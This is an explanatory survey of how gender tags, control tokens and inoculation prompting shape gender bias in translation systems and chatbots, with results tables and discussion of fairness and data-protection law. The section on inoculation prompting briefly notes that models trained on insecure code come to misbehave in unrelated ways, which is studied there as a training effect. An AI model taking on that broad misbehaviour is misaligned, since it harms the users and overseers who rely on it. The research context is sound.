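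If a model already makes most chefs women, matching either labour statistics or parity would reduce the number of women. Using labour statistics also requires choosing a country and year, because a story set in a hospital in 1950 would need different figures from one set today. The American figures count only men and women, so a model that matches them would never write about a non-binary nurse. An even split between two tokens also leaves out non-binary people. *Tag-First* allows a separate probability for them, but the user has to decide what it should be.

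## How far the control carries over to new cases

Training a model with gender tags might reduce its bias even when nobody sets a tag. The tags might also keep working in a larger model, in another kind of conversation, or where the context strongly suggests the other gender. The evidence differs for each of these possibilities.

### With the tag left out

Saunders and colleagues tested their translation models on WinoMT sentences with and without tags. The table shows how often the translation gave the correct gender to the person the pronoun refers to.

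| Training set | German, no tag | German, correct tag | Spanish, no tag | Spanish, correct tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 60.1% | – | 49.6% | – |
| Original, no tags | 82.3% | – | 66.3% | – |
| V1 | 81.5% | 81.7% | 67.3% | 69.0% |
| V2 | 71.2% | 84.1% | 52.1% | 70.9% |
| V3 | 57.5% | 77.4% | 47.9% | 80.6% |
| V4 | 60.5% | 80.6% | 48.5% | 83.1% |

Without tags, V3 scored slightly below the baseline in both languages. The test sentences still contained pronouns such as "she" that gave the necessary information, but V3 had not become any better at using them.

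V1 did almost as well without tags as with them. It was the only tagged set that kept pronouns such as "her" in its sentences about occupations, so the model could learn to choose the noun's gender from the pronouns. V2 still gained 11 points in German without tags, possibly because the model had seen more sentences about occupations. V1's gain came with heavy spill-over to the other person in the sentence, so it isn't a clear success.

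The formula from the first section shows how a tag can control a bias without removing it. Tagged training mainly improves p(y|x,c), the text the model writes for each gender, rather than p(c|x), the probability it implicitly assigns to each gender. When the input contains "(F)", the model can reduce its loss by learning to write "Trainerin" after that tag, without inferring the trainer's gender from the rest of the input. Suppose a model refers to 74% of doctors as male. After tagged training, it could write "she" every time it receives the "female" tag and still refer to 74% of doctors as male when it receives no tag.

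A developer who also wants a better default can include untagged training examples with a different balance. The developer can instead have a program tag every sentence, as Saunders and colleagues did.

### Prefixes that developers drop after training

Some recent training methods exploit the gap between tagged and untagged behaviour. In inoculation prompting, developers begin the training examples with an instruction that asks for an unwanted trait, then leave the instruction out when the model is in use. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. The model picked up both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English once the instruction was removed, but still often used capitals.

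Tan and colleagues suggest that the prefix makes the Spanish less surprising to the model, so training puts less pressure on it to change how it answers in general. V3's tags may have worked similarly, by accounting for each feminine form so that the model's default did not have to change.

Another experiment is closer to the problem of gender balance. Half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, and the model then used Spanish about 60% of the time. When only the Spanish half had the prefix, the model reliably answered in French once the prefix was removed. By analogy, a developer could put a "male" tag on texts that mention only men, so that the model's default would follow the untagged texts. But the experiment didn't test gender, and GPT-4.1 had no earlier habit of answering English questions in Spanish. The prefix kept it from learning a new habit, whereas a model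 already has assumptions about doctors before any tagged training begins.

The prefix needs a meaning that the model has learned. Models that learn to write insecure code can start to behave badly in unrelated ways. A prefix describing the bad behaviour greatly reduced this effect, but a meaningless string did not. Tan and colleagues also taught a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, to use capitals after "You are Alice" and Spanish after "You are Bob". Prefixes that relied on these associations then worked. An arbitrary token such as "f1 m0" might therefore have the same effect as a descriptive prefix after enough training.

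Even a meaningful prefix can fail. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prefixes asking for harmful behaviour often didn't produce it, perhaps because the models refused. The paper cites earlier evidence that a prefix works better the more strongly it brings out the trait, so developers can test how strongly a prefix does this before training with it.

A different paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), applied the method to a misleading correlation. Every review in its training data that mentioned ambience had a high rating, so the model could learn to rely on the word instead of the reviewer's opinion. The researchers told the model to rely on this correlation during training, then dropped the instruction. With the best of six wordings of the instruction, the model recovered most of the accuracy it would otherwise have lost on reviews where the correlation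 was reversed. The link between "nurse" and "she" is a correlation of the same kind, so the method might help there too.

Tan and colleagues found that some prompts could still bring out the unwanted trait, including "You write insecure code", which they had not used in training. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes a way to narrow the range of prompts that do this. The fixed prefix goes only on examples that contain the trait, and the clean examples get neutral instructions, unrelated statements or negated versions of the prefix. The model then has to distinguish the prefix from similar text, much as V3's pairs of tags forced the model to distinguish two people.

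### Where the default comes from

Without a tag, a model returns to its default, which can come from several stages of training. Gadhia and colleagues found that the later stages of OLMo 3's training made female characters more common, but the original model's occupational stereotypes persisted throughout. Across all stages, the odds of a female character were 8.21 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, but only 0.006 times as high for a carpenter. The secretary's odds were therefore more than a thousand times the carpenter's, while all the later training together roughly tripled the odds. Including a university degree in the description doubled the odds of a female character.

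The initial training seems to determine which jobs the model associates with women, and the later stages make women more common overall. Brief training with tags would have to undo both effects to give the model a neutral default.

When the prompt stated a character's gender, a classifier found that gender in 90.5% of the stories, the other gender in 5.5% and no gender in 4.0%, though some of these mismatches will be the classifier's mistakes. But stating the gender also introduced a difference in tone. The later training stages made stories less positive, and when the prompt stated the gender, the drop was smaller for women than for men, which a test that only checks for "he" and "she" would miss. This difference largely disappeared when the model chose the character's gender itself.

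### The four bins in a larger chatbot

In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) added the tokens for the four genderedness bins from the fantasy dialogues to BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as the earlier model. They had it reply to 2,000 conversations from a small-talk collection and 2,000 from Reddit, using the same token for every reply.

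The table appears to give separate percentages for replies with at least one male word and replies with at least one female word, since the two figures for the "both" token add up to more than 100% in small talk. The last column shows how many of the Reddit replies a classifier flagged as offensive.

| Token | Male words, small talk | Female words, small talk | Male words, Reddit | Female words, Reddit | Offensive, Reddit |
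|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human replies | 8.1% | 6.2% | 14.2% | 5.15% | 16.5% |
| BlenderBot, no token | 4.3% | 4.1% | 10.4% | 2.7% | 10.0% |
| No gendered words | 0.8% | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.5% | 5.3% |
| Female only | 2.15% | 68.4% | 2.7% | 39.7% | 9.8% |
| Male only | 65.5% | 2.9% | 36.8% | 2.0% | 8.6% |
| Both | 49.4% | 57.1% | 29.2% | 27.6% | 9.6% |

The tokens still work on Reddit conversations, but less reliably than on small talk. If the percentages count replies, the female-only token failed to produce a female word in about 32% of the small-talk replies and 60% of the Reddit ones. The difference may be because BlenderBot's later training used conversations by crowdworkers, which are more like the small talk.

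The token for no gendered words made such words less frequent in both collections. On Reddit, though, male words were still about three times as common as female ones, compared with about four times without the token. The token reduced the amount of gendered wording much more than it reduced the imbalance between the remaining male and female words.

The results also fill a gap in the 2019 study, which measured offensive language only for a model that combined the token with extra training data. Here the token for no gendered words nearly halved the number of offensive replies on Reddit, while the other three tokens hardly changed it, so the choice of token probably caused the reduction.

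The token made almost no difference when people were trying to provoke the chatbot. In 180 such conversations, human judges found 55.6% of the replies acceptable with the token and 55.0% without it. Xu and colleagues note that this may be the wrong test for a method aimed at gender bias. But one of their examples shows why the token wouldn't help much. When someone wrote "Women belong in the home", the ordinary BlenderBot answered "They sure do". The reply agrees with a sexist statement without using a gendered word, so the token would not prevent it.

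People found the chatbot equally engaging with and without the token, and Xu and colleagues recommended using the token. The chatbot's perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next word of human replies, rose from 8.8 to 9.7, which they considered acceptable. They acknowledged that the method covers only explicitly gendered words on a fixed list and assumes two genders.

### Names, topics and stereotypes

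A word list also can't detect a chatbot that talks about shopping with women and finance with men. In *Hi, my name is Martha*, Smith and Williams (2021) looked for such differences by having two copies of BlenderBot talk to each other for 12 turns. One copy opened with "Hi! My name is" and one of 383 first names. In about a million conversations, "mom", "fashion" and "romance" were among the most overused words when the name was a woman's, and "finance", "poker" and "engineering" when it was a man's.

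They also measured bias with the 2020 classifier that guesses the gender of a speaker or addressee. If nothing in a conversation depended on the gender of the name, the classifier would be right 50% of the time, so they counted every percentage point above 50% as bias. The largest BlenderBot had a bias of 1.40 points, compared with 0.20 and 0.57 for two smaller versions. The effect on a single line is tiny, but the classifier is weak on ordinary conversation, so the true difference may be larger.

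To reduce the bias, Smith and Williams trained BlenderBot further on its own conversations with two kinds of control string:

- **Classifier string.** If the classifier gave one gender a probability above 55%, the line's string named the speaker and that gender. Otherwise the string was "neutral".
- **Word-frequency string.** For each word, they compared its frequency in conversations with names of the given gender to its frequency in all conversations. If the average ratio for a line was above 1.008, the string was "bias", and otherwise it was "no_bias".

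During generation, the string was always "neutral" or "no_bias". The comparison models were one trained on the same conversations without strings, one trained with the names scrambled at random, and one trained with a penalty for overused words. The tests also included openings without a name, such as "I am a petite woman".

The table's word-use columns show how much the use of the most female-leaning sixth and the most male-leaning sixth of the words differed between the two groups of conversations. Lower values are better throughout.

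| Model | Classifier bias, names | Female-leaning words | Male-leaning words | Classifier bias, other openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.40 | 5.90 | 7.61 | 2.92 |
| Further training only | 1.10 | 5.96 | 8.21 | 2.47 |
| Scrambled names | 0.15 | 2.30 | 2.55 | 2.32 |
| Classifier string | 0.89 | 14.21 | 15.41 | 2.85 |
| Word-frequency string | 0.12 | 10.46 | 10.38 | 1.75 |
| Penalty for overused words | 0.34 | 4.94 | 5.42 | 1.26 |

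Both strings reduced the bias the classifier could detect after a name but increased the differences in word use. Smith and Williams suggest that control strings are an indirect method, because the model has to infer which properties of a line the string refers to. The word-frequency string may also have overcorrected. A line got the label "no_bias" even if its words were typical of the other gender, so the model may have learned to use those words more. This would fit the classifier's guesses for the second speaker, which were slightly worse than chance.

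The classifier string was not very successful even as measured by the classifier. Further training alone produced more than half of the same improvement for names, and it did better than the string for the other openings. The word-frequency string carried over better, with 1.75 points compared with 2.47. Scrambling was among the best methods for names but helped little with the other openings, where the word "woman" stated the gender directly.

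In a related experiment in *Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2020) put a fixed string before the input and left the model's parameters unchanged. They asked the chatbot DialoGPT questions such as what a person was known for, using first names popular among Black or White Americans. A classifier then scored how positively each answer presented the person.

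| Names | Black names, no string | White names, no string | Black names, with string | White names, with string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used in choosing the string | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| New | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The gap for new names fell from 0.08 to 0.02, so the effect wasn't limited to the names used to choose the string. These names differ by race, so the result is only indirect evidence about gender. However, similar strings also narrowed the gap in negative descriptions between "the man" and "the woman" in GPT-2.

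As a side effect, the strings changed the topic of the text. One meant to reduce racial bias in GPT-2 filled the text with words about photography and nature. Descriptions can become more equal because the model is writing about something else.

### When the context overrides the token

A model's output can also fail to match its token. *FAST* (Chai, Pryzant and colleagues, 2022) studied this in a model that wrote headlines for news articles, with a token for "short" (up to about 55 characters) or "long". The generated headline was the length the token specified 89.6% of the time when that was also the length of the article's real headline, but only 64.1% of the time when it wasn't.

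A classifier given only the article predicted whether its headline was long or short with 73% accuracy, compared with 64% for always guessing "long". Longer articles tended to have longer headlines, and articles on niche topics, such as a weather service called Saildrone, tended to have short ones. The model had learned to use these clues alongside the token.

The same can happen with gender. Suppose 95 of 100 training stories about nurses have the "female" tag and five have the "male" tag. A model that ignores the tag and gives "she" a probability of 0.95 has an average loss for that word of

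−0.95 · log 0.95 − 0.05 · log 0.05 ≈ 0.20

With an even split, ignoring the tag would give a loss of −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Using the tag therefore reduces the loss less than a third as much when the context already predicts the gender. If every nurse in the data were a woman, using the tag would not reduce the loss at all, so training would not push the model to learn what "male" means in a story about a nurse. The speech translation systems whose tags always agreed with the speaker's voice had a similar problem.

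Incidental details can also affect which gender a model infers. *Guilt by Association* (2026) tested nine language models by asking for a person's likely gender after a sentence containing a stereotyped concept. Even when the person had nothing to do with the concept, female-associated concepts raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. On average, the shift was 73% as large as when the person was actively involved with it. The study didn't test control tokens, but it suggests that much of a story's background could counteract a token's effect.

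Chai and colleagues tried two remedies. The first samples each training example with a weight of 1 / p(c|x), so that rare combinations appear more often. In the nurse example, each man would get a weight of 1 / 0.05 = 20 and each woman about 1.05, so each group would have a total weight of 100. The drawback is that the same five male nurses appear repeatedly.

Their second method, FAST, creates new examples instead. For each original example, an ordinary model with tokens writes an output for every label the example didn't have. A classifier discards the outputs that don't match their label, and the model trains again on the original examples and the remaining new ones. The table shows how often the output matched the token in three tasks.

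| Task | Ordinary tokens | Weighted examples | FAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines (length) | 78.0% | 79.0% | 82.5% |
| Summaries of peer reviews (purpose of the sentence) | 76.5% | 71.2% | 87.1% |
| Search advertisements (selling point) | 68.1% | 70.1% | 80.5% |

The classifier discarded 25% to 40% of the new examples as bad outputs. Without this step, accuracy for headlines fell to 73%, below that of ordinary tokens. Human judges saw a smaller benefit from FAST, finding the requested selling point in 58.4% of its advertisements and in 52.1% of those from the ordinary model.

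For gender, FAST would add a story about a male nurse for every one about a female nurse. Making gender-swapped copies with a word list does much the same. But Chai and colleagues caution that FAST assumes every label suits every context. For example, a summary can't truthfully mention a reply to reviewers if there was none. Similarly, a model asked to continue a story about someone's father should probably ignore a "female" tag meant for him, so following every tag isn't always the right goal.

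### Trained tokens and plain instructions

Current language models follow instructions well, which may make a trained token unnecessary for some uses. The results of Lee and colleagues and of Jiang and colleagues suggest that an instruction is usually enough to set one speaker's gender, but not to set a gender balance over many answers. Few studies directly compare instructions and trained tokens in the same recent model.

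Prompts that don't request a specific gender leave existing biases largely in place. According to *Bias after Prompting* (2025), the gender bias of language models before prompting correlated at 0.97 or more with their bias when they reasoned step by step, and simpler prompts gave similar results. Accuracy was also consistently higher for sentences with male pronouns. The high correlation shows that the more biased models stayed more biased, but the overall amount of bias could still have changed.

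An instruction such as "make the second nurse a man and leave the doctor's gender open" can describe a case nobody labelled, whereas a token can only express the labels from its training. However, a developer can thoroughly test a few tokens, but not the countless ways users can phrase an instruction.

An ordinary instruction can also serve as a training label, as "You always speak in Spanish" did in the experiments of Tan and colleagues, where it worked. A developer could likewise use "the nurse is a man" as a label, whose meaning the model would have learned before this training. To find out whether the additional training is worthwhile, researchers would have to compare it with the instruction alone in the same model, including in stories where everything else suggests that the nurse is a woman.

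## Arguments for and against conditioning on gender

Whether a text generator should take someone's gender as an input depends partly on who supplies it, so an argument that works in one case can fail in another. A woman may tell a translation system her gender so that it translates "tired" as "cansada" in a Spanish email. A system may also infer her gender from her name or voice without asking. Or a developer may choose one setting for every user, such as the token for replies without gendered words.

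### The case for stating gender

The case for explicit conditioning has three premises. First, some outputs have to mark gender. Second, a model that isn't given the correct gender will fill one in based on stereotypes. Third, people can inspect and correct a visible setting, but not a hidden inference. If all three are true, including a person's gender in the input is better than leaving it out.

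A Spanish adjective about the speaker often has to be masculine or feminine, but a writer can usually find another construction. Instead of "estoy cansada" ("I'm tired"), a woman could write "no me quedan fuerzas" ("I have no strength left"). Avoiding gender this way adds words or changes the meaning. It works least well for people who want the text to show their gender, because gender-neutral wording can't do that.

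The masculine default in translation is strong evidence that models guess gender when it isn't specified. These guesses don't always follow stereotypes. When models generated fictional American workers, for example, most of the chefs were women. But the argument for conditioning requires only that the guess depends on the training data and not on the person.

A more serious reply is that a system can show both versions, which avoids guessing without requiring it to know anyone's gender. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) recommends this approach for open-ended tasks, such as translating "O bir doktor", because the user then has to decide openly. Showing both versions works well for a short translation but would be tiresome in a long conversation with a chatbot.

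A visible setting shows which gender tag is in use, but not everything the tag changes. When a menu shows "female", the tag may also have changed the words about another person or the salary that the model recommends, and someone still has to check the output to find out.

### Hiding gender from the model

The opposite approach is to keep gender out of the input. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, call this "fairness through blindness". The system ignores protected attributes, which are personal characteristics, such as sex or race, that discrimination law covers. They object mainly that other information often gives the attribute away. For example, months of online activity can reveal someone's sexual orientation even after a website deletes that field from their profile. A chatbot gets similar clues from a first name, a mention of "my husband" or the topics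 a user brings up.

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, express this as an equation. Let z be a person's gender and x everything else in the input. If some function g can work out the gender from the rest, so that z = g(x), then any rule f that uses gender has an equivalent that doesn't take it as an input:

f(x, z) = f(x, g(x))

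The version on the right is formally blind to gender but treats everyone exactly as the version on the left does.

Usually the other information reveals gender only in part, which causes a different problem. Lipton and colleagues simulated hiring data in which employers chose people purely by work experience. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women averaged 5. Women also had longer hair, which played no part in hiring. The researchers then applied a method that uses gender in training to even out the hiring rates but withholds it when the model makes decisions. The model nearly equalised the rates by favouring people with long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with 12 or more years of experience, whom the employers would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men the employers would have rejected.

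The researchers found a similar pattern in the records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme, after adding artificial bias by changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections. The same method turned 43 admissions into rejections, including those of five women whose profiles resembled men's. A separate admission threshold for each gender avoids this, because the highest-rated applicants of each gender still get in first. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) warns that methods that hide the attribute in this way could amplify the injustice that developers want to correct.

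Translation could have a similar problem if a developer hides the speaker's gender but trains the system to produce equal numbers of masculine and feminine endings. The system might then write "cansada" (the feminine form of "tired") for people whose topics and style resemble those of the women in its data, and the masculine "cansado" for a woman who writes about poker. However, employers compare candidates, whereas giving one person a feminine ending doesn't disadvantage anyone else. The hiring example therefore shows that hiding gender doesn't make a system neutral, but it doesn't show that every system should collect gender.

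### Giving the model the label

In *Balancing out Bias*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) tested the effect of giving a model the protected attribute as an input. One task was to identify, from a short biography, which of 28 professions a person had. The model had one component for all biographies and an additional one for each gender.

To measure fairness, the researchers compared how often the model recognised women and men in each profession. If it recognised 80% of male surgeons and 64% of female surgeons, the gap for surgeons would be 16 points. They then combined the gaps for all professions into an average that gives large gaps more weight.

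| Model | Accuracy | Gap between women and men |
|---|---|---|
| No gender input | 82.3% | 16.0 |
| Gender input | 82.4% | 19.2 |
| Balanced training | 79.4% | 9.7 |
| Balanced training and gender input | 79.4% | 9.2 |

Adding gender to the input and changing nothing else widened the gap, probably because the model could rely more directly on the link between gender and profession in the data. Balancing the data meant removing biographies until each profession had as many women as men. This left about 37,000 of the 257,000 biographies, and the smaller dataset may explain the loss of accuracy. With balanced data, adding gender to the input narrowed the gap by only half a point, about as much as the results varied between training runs.

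The other task was to classify the mood of tweets, with a label for whether the tweet resembled African American or Standard American English. The training data had a strong artificial link between dialect and mood. The label alone more than doubled the gap, from 31.0 to 65.2 points. Han and colleagues write that the label raised accuracy on both tasks, but on this task accuracy fell from 71.6% to 64.8%. With balanced training, the gap was 21.5 points without the label and 13.8 with it. So a label can make a model fairer, but it can also make it less fair if the developer leaves misleading correlations in the training data.

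If the gender is unknown, the model can average its predictions over the possible genders g:

p(y|x) = Σ p(g) · p(y|x, g), summing over g

A classifier can average its two probabilities for "surgeon", one for each gender, and give a sensible answer. This average has the same form as the sum over tags for a text generator, except that the developer chooses p(g), for example 0.5 for each gender, so clues in x can't change it. A translation system still has to write either the masculine "cansado" or the feminine "cansada", which can't be averaged, so fairness methods for classifiers don't remove the reason for asking the user which form to use.

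### Inferring gender from a name, face or voice

The first objection to conditioning on gender concerns where the labels come from. Sun and colleagues note that the records needed for gender tags can be costly to obtain. A system in use can either ask people for their gender or infer it. *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services* says that asking is more accurate and avoids the offence of assigning people to categories, but isn't feasible in large studies of historical data. The same may be true of the parliamentary speeches, but a chatbot can ask its user.

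In *Performance of name-to-gender inference*, Sebo, Shamsi and Wang (2026) tested three widely used tools on the names of 11,999 marathon runners who had reported their gender as female or male. The table shows the percentage of runners each tool mislabelled or couldn't classify.

| Tool | All runners | European nationalities | Asian nationalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| NamSor | 4.8% | 0.4% | 12.8% |
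| genderize.io | 8.0% | 2.4% | 17.3% |
| Gender API | 8.7% | 2.4% | 18.6% |

Genderize.io failed half the time for runners from Singapore. Gender is hard to infer from Chinese names partly because names with different characters, some more common for women and others for men, can look identical in Latin letters. Gender API labelled 12.1% of women as men but 4.7% of men as women, so it partly reproduced the masculine default.

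A system could use only confident inferences. When Sebo and colleagues kept only the NamSor labels with at least 90% confidence, about 1% of those labels were wrong, but roughly 21% of the runners had no label. The system would have to ask these people or use neutral wording for them. Once it can do either, there is less reason to infer anyone's gender.

Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, argue that error rates from one group of people don't carry over to another, so a developer can't know how often a tool misgenders users without asking them. For example, Andrea and Nicola are usually men's names in Italy and women's names in Germany. People also change their names, and a name may show how others perceive someone but not how that person identifies. If a tool labels every unfamiliar name as male because that is most often correct, all its errors on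 those names affect people who aren't men.

Inference from appearance has similar problems. Keyes (2018), in *The Misgendering Machines*, reviewed 58 papers on recognising gender in images of faces. 94.8% of the papers treated gender as having only two categories, 72.4% as unchangeable and 60.3% as a matter of physical features. A system built on these assumptions can't label a non-binary person correctly and is likely to mislabel transgender people. Keyes cites research showing that misgendering affected people's self-esteem and made them feel more stigmatised, and argues that it is discrimination when errors fall disproportionately on one group. *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?* (2018) counts inference from audio as part of the same technology, so the criticism also applies to translation systems that infer the speaker's gender from the voice.

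A supporter of inferring gender from names could reply that defaulting to the masculine is often worse. NamSor labelled 5.1% of women as men, whereas Microsoft's original speech translation system got about 90% of women's gendered words wrong in Spanish. An inferred label would help most women, but the remaining errors would fall on people with unusual or misleading names, and would recur in every text because the name stays the same. Asking the person is a third option, and it is better than both whenever the person can answer.

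### Too few labels

People who are willing to state their gender may find that no label fits. If the only choices are "male" and "female", a non-binary person has to pick a wrong one. Even a third label, "neutral", doesn't distinguish wording that conceals a person's gender from wording that expresses it with a new form.

Naming the setting after the wording instead of the person would help. A user who selects "feminine forms" gets the Spanish "cansada" ("tired") without declaring a gender. Someone who uses feminine forms in Spanish and neutral ones in English, or whose gender varies, could change the setting for each text.

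### Whether different treatment is unfair

Another objection is that treating people differently by gender is suspect in itself. Lipton and colleagues use "treatment disparity" to mean formally treating members of different groups differently. They distinguish it from "disparate treatment", the American legal term for intentional discrimination. A group tag creates treatment disparity by design, since the same request can produce "cansado" or "cansada" depending on the tag, but that alone doesn't make it unfair.

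Dwork and colleagues define fairness as treating similar people similarly. For two people a and b, let d(a, b) be a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much they differ in ways relevant to the task. Let M(a) and M(b) be the probabilities of the possible outcomes for each of them. The system is fair if, for every pair,

D(M(a), M(b)) ≤ d(a, b)

D is the largest difference between the two people's chances of any outcome or set of outcomes. The distance between two job applicants with the same qualifications is close to 0, so a chatbot should give them nearly the same salary advice. A man and a woman who want to say "I'm tired" in Spanish need different forms of the adjective, "cansado" and "cansada", so the distance between them can be 1.

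The definition also helps with harder cases, such as the medical example of a headache with blurred vision. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the emergency room 90 percentage points more often for 25-year-old men than for 25-year-old women, so D is at least 0.90. This difference would be fair only if gender alone made the two patients at least 0.90 apart for this decision.

Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the distances is one of the most difficult parts of their approach. They want the choice to be public and open to revision. They also suggest letting users specify which attributes a service may take into account. A woman could then allow a chatbot to use her gender for word endings but not for career advice. They leave open whether it makes sense to use different distances for different users.

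Wang and colleagues argue that fairness researchers have become too quick to treat any difference between groups as bias. Of 37 earlier fairness tests for language models, 32 rewarded treating all groups alike. The team wrote eight new tests with 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. The correct answer distinguishes between groups in half of the questions, as when a law applies to only one group, and treats them alike in the rest. Four tests concern facts and four concern values, such as which of two assumptions about people would be more harmful.

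Let A be the number of correct answers to the 1,000 questions that require a distinction. Let E be the number of times the model makes a distinction in the other 1,000, where it shouldn't. The two scores are

difference awareness = A / 1,000

contextual awareness = A / (A + E)

A model that always distinguished between groups, and always chose the right group when there was one, would score 1 for difference awareness but only 1,000 / 2,000 = 0.5 for contextual awareness. Random guessing would score about a third on both.

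The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two popular fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on either of the new measures, difference awareness and contextual awareness. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. In three of the larger models, prompts asking for unbiased answers reduced difference awareness in nearly every test. For instance, a model that had correctly answered that women were over-represented in an occupation would then answer that neither gender was. Prompts that encouraged distinctions improved difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness.

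The scores combine gender with race, religion and other characteristics, so they don't show how well the models handled gender alone. Multiple-choice questions also don't test gendered wording. But the results are good evidence against a general instruction to ignore gender, because such an instruction can make factual answers worse. A tag that affects only word endings has a narrower purpose and doesn't require the model to determine when gender is relevant.

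### Data protection and discrimination law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which is any information relating to an identifiable person. This includes a gender that a user states, or that a system infers and links to the user's account. A company needs a legal basis for using this data, such as consent, and may process only what its purpose requires. It must also keep the data accurate and correct mistakes on request.

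The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to some categories of personal data, including health and sexual orientation, but not gender. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that this protection also covers information that indirectly reveals sexual orientation. A "female" speaker tag on a letter about "my wife" might therefore be covered, because the two together suggest the writer's sexual orientation.

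In 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case involving a similar choice between gendered and neutral wording. The French association Mousse had complained that the railway company SNCF Connect made online customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame". The court found that a title did not appear indispensable for selling a train ticket, since the company could address customers with generic, inclusive phrases. A translation service has a better argument for asking about gender, because it can't otherwise know whether a user who writes "I'm tired" wants "cansado" or "cansada". But the ruling concerned forms of address, and it is unsettled whether it applies to grammatical agreement in generated text. It is also unclear whether a wrong "he" about a real person is inaccurate data that the developer has to correct. Neither question arises when the tags apply only to invented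 characters.

The United States has no general federal rule on gender as an input to software, but its discrimination laws apply to particular activities. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of sex in hiring, pay or working conditions. It also forbids job advertisements that indicate a preference for one sex, so a generated advertisement for "a young man" could break the law through its wording alone. Both rules have a narrow exception for jobs where sex is a genuine requirement. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by sex in any part of a credit transaction.

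These laws apply less directly to most generated text. Sun and colleagues distinguish allocation bias, the unfair distribution of resources, from representation bias, which harms the way a group appears. The employment and credit laws mainly address allocation, while using "he" for every doctor is representation bias. A chatbot that advises a woman to ask for a lower salary is an intermediate case, because the advice could reduce her income but the developer isn't her employer.

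Lipton and colleagues say that the legal status of treatment disparity is debated, and that even a formally blind model could count as disparate treatment. Wang and colleagues see American law moving towards ignoring group differences, citing the Supreme Court's decision against Harvard's race-conscious admissions. They think this trend doesn't necessarily prohibit algorithms that take such differences into account, and that the policies generally don't apply to generative models.

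### The arguments in each case

The table shows how each argument applies when a user states a preference for a text about themselves, when the system infers a gender, and when one setting is used for everyone.

| Argument | User's stated preference | System's inference | Developer's fixed setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some wording must mark gender | Supports the label if the user wants a gendered form | Shows a need for the label but doesn't justify inferring it | Doesn't help, since no single gender suits everyone |
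| Without a label, the model guesses | The user's choice replaces the guess | A different guess replaces it | One answer for everyone replaces it |
| People can correct a visible setting | The user can | The user can only if the system shows the inference | The developer can, but the user can't |
| The label requires personal data | The user supplies it for a known purpose | The system may use data without the user's knowledge | No personal data needed |
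| The label misgenders people | Rarely, if the choices are adequate | Yes, and repeatedly for the same people | Yes, if the setting is "male" or "female" |
| There are too few labels | Some users find none that fits | Names and voices don't show whether someone is non-binary | Everyone gets the same form |
| Different treatment is suspect | Acceptable for grammar, doubtful for advice | The same, but without the user's agreement | Doesn't apply to the setting |

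The case for conditioning on gender is strongest when users state a preference for text about themselves, because the person affected makes the choice. This reason doesn't apply when the text is about someone else. A manager who tags a colleague as "male" when generating a reference letter supplies data about the colleague, who may never see the tag.

### Neutral wording without personal data

An output token for neutral wording, like the one in the fantasy dialogues, requires no information about anyone's gender in training or in use, so the objections to collecting or inferring gender don't apply. The objection to giving different people different labels doesn't apply either, because every request can have the same token.

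A fixed neutral setting can still erase a person's stated gender. The developer could let users override it, and the system would then store a preference only for those who choose one. The token also doesn't remove clues to gender from the input, such as a name, so a chatbot can recommend a lower salary to Emily than to Greg even in gender-neutral wording.
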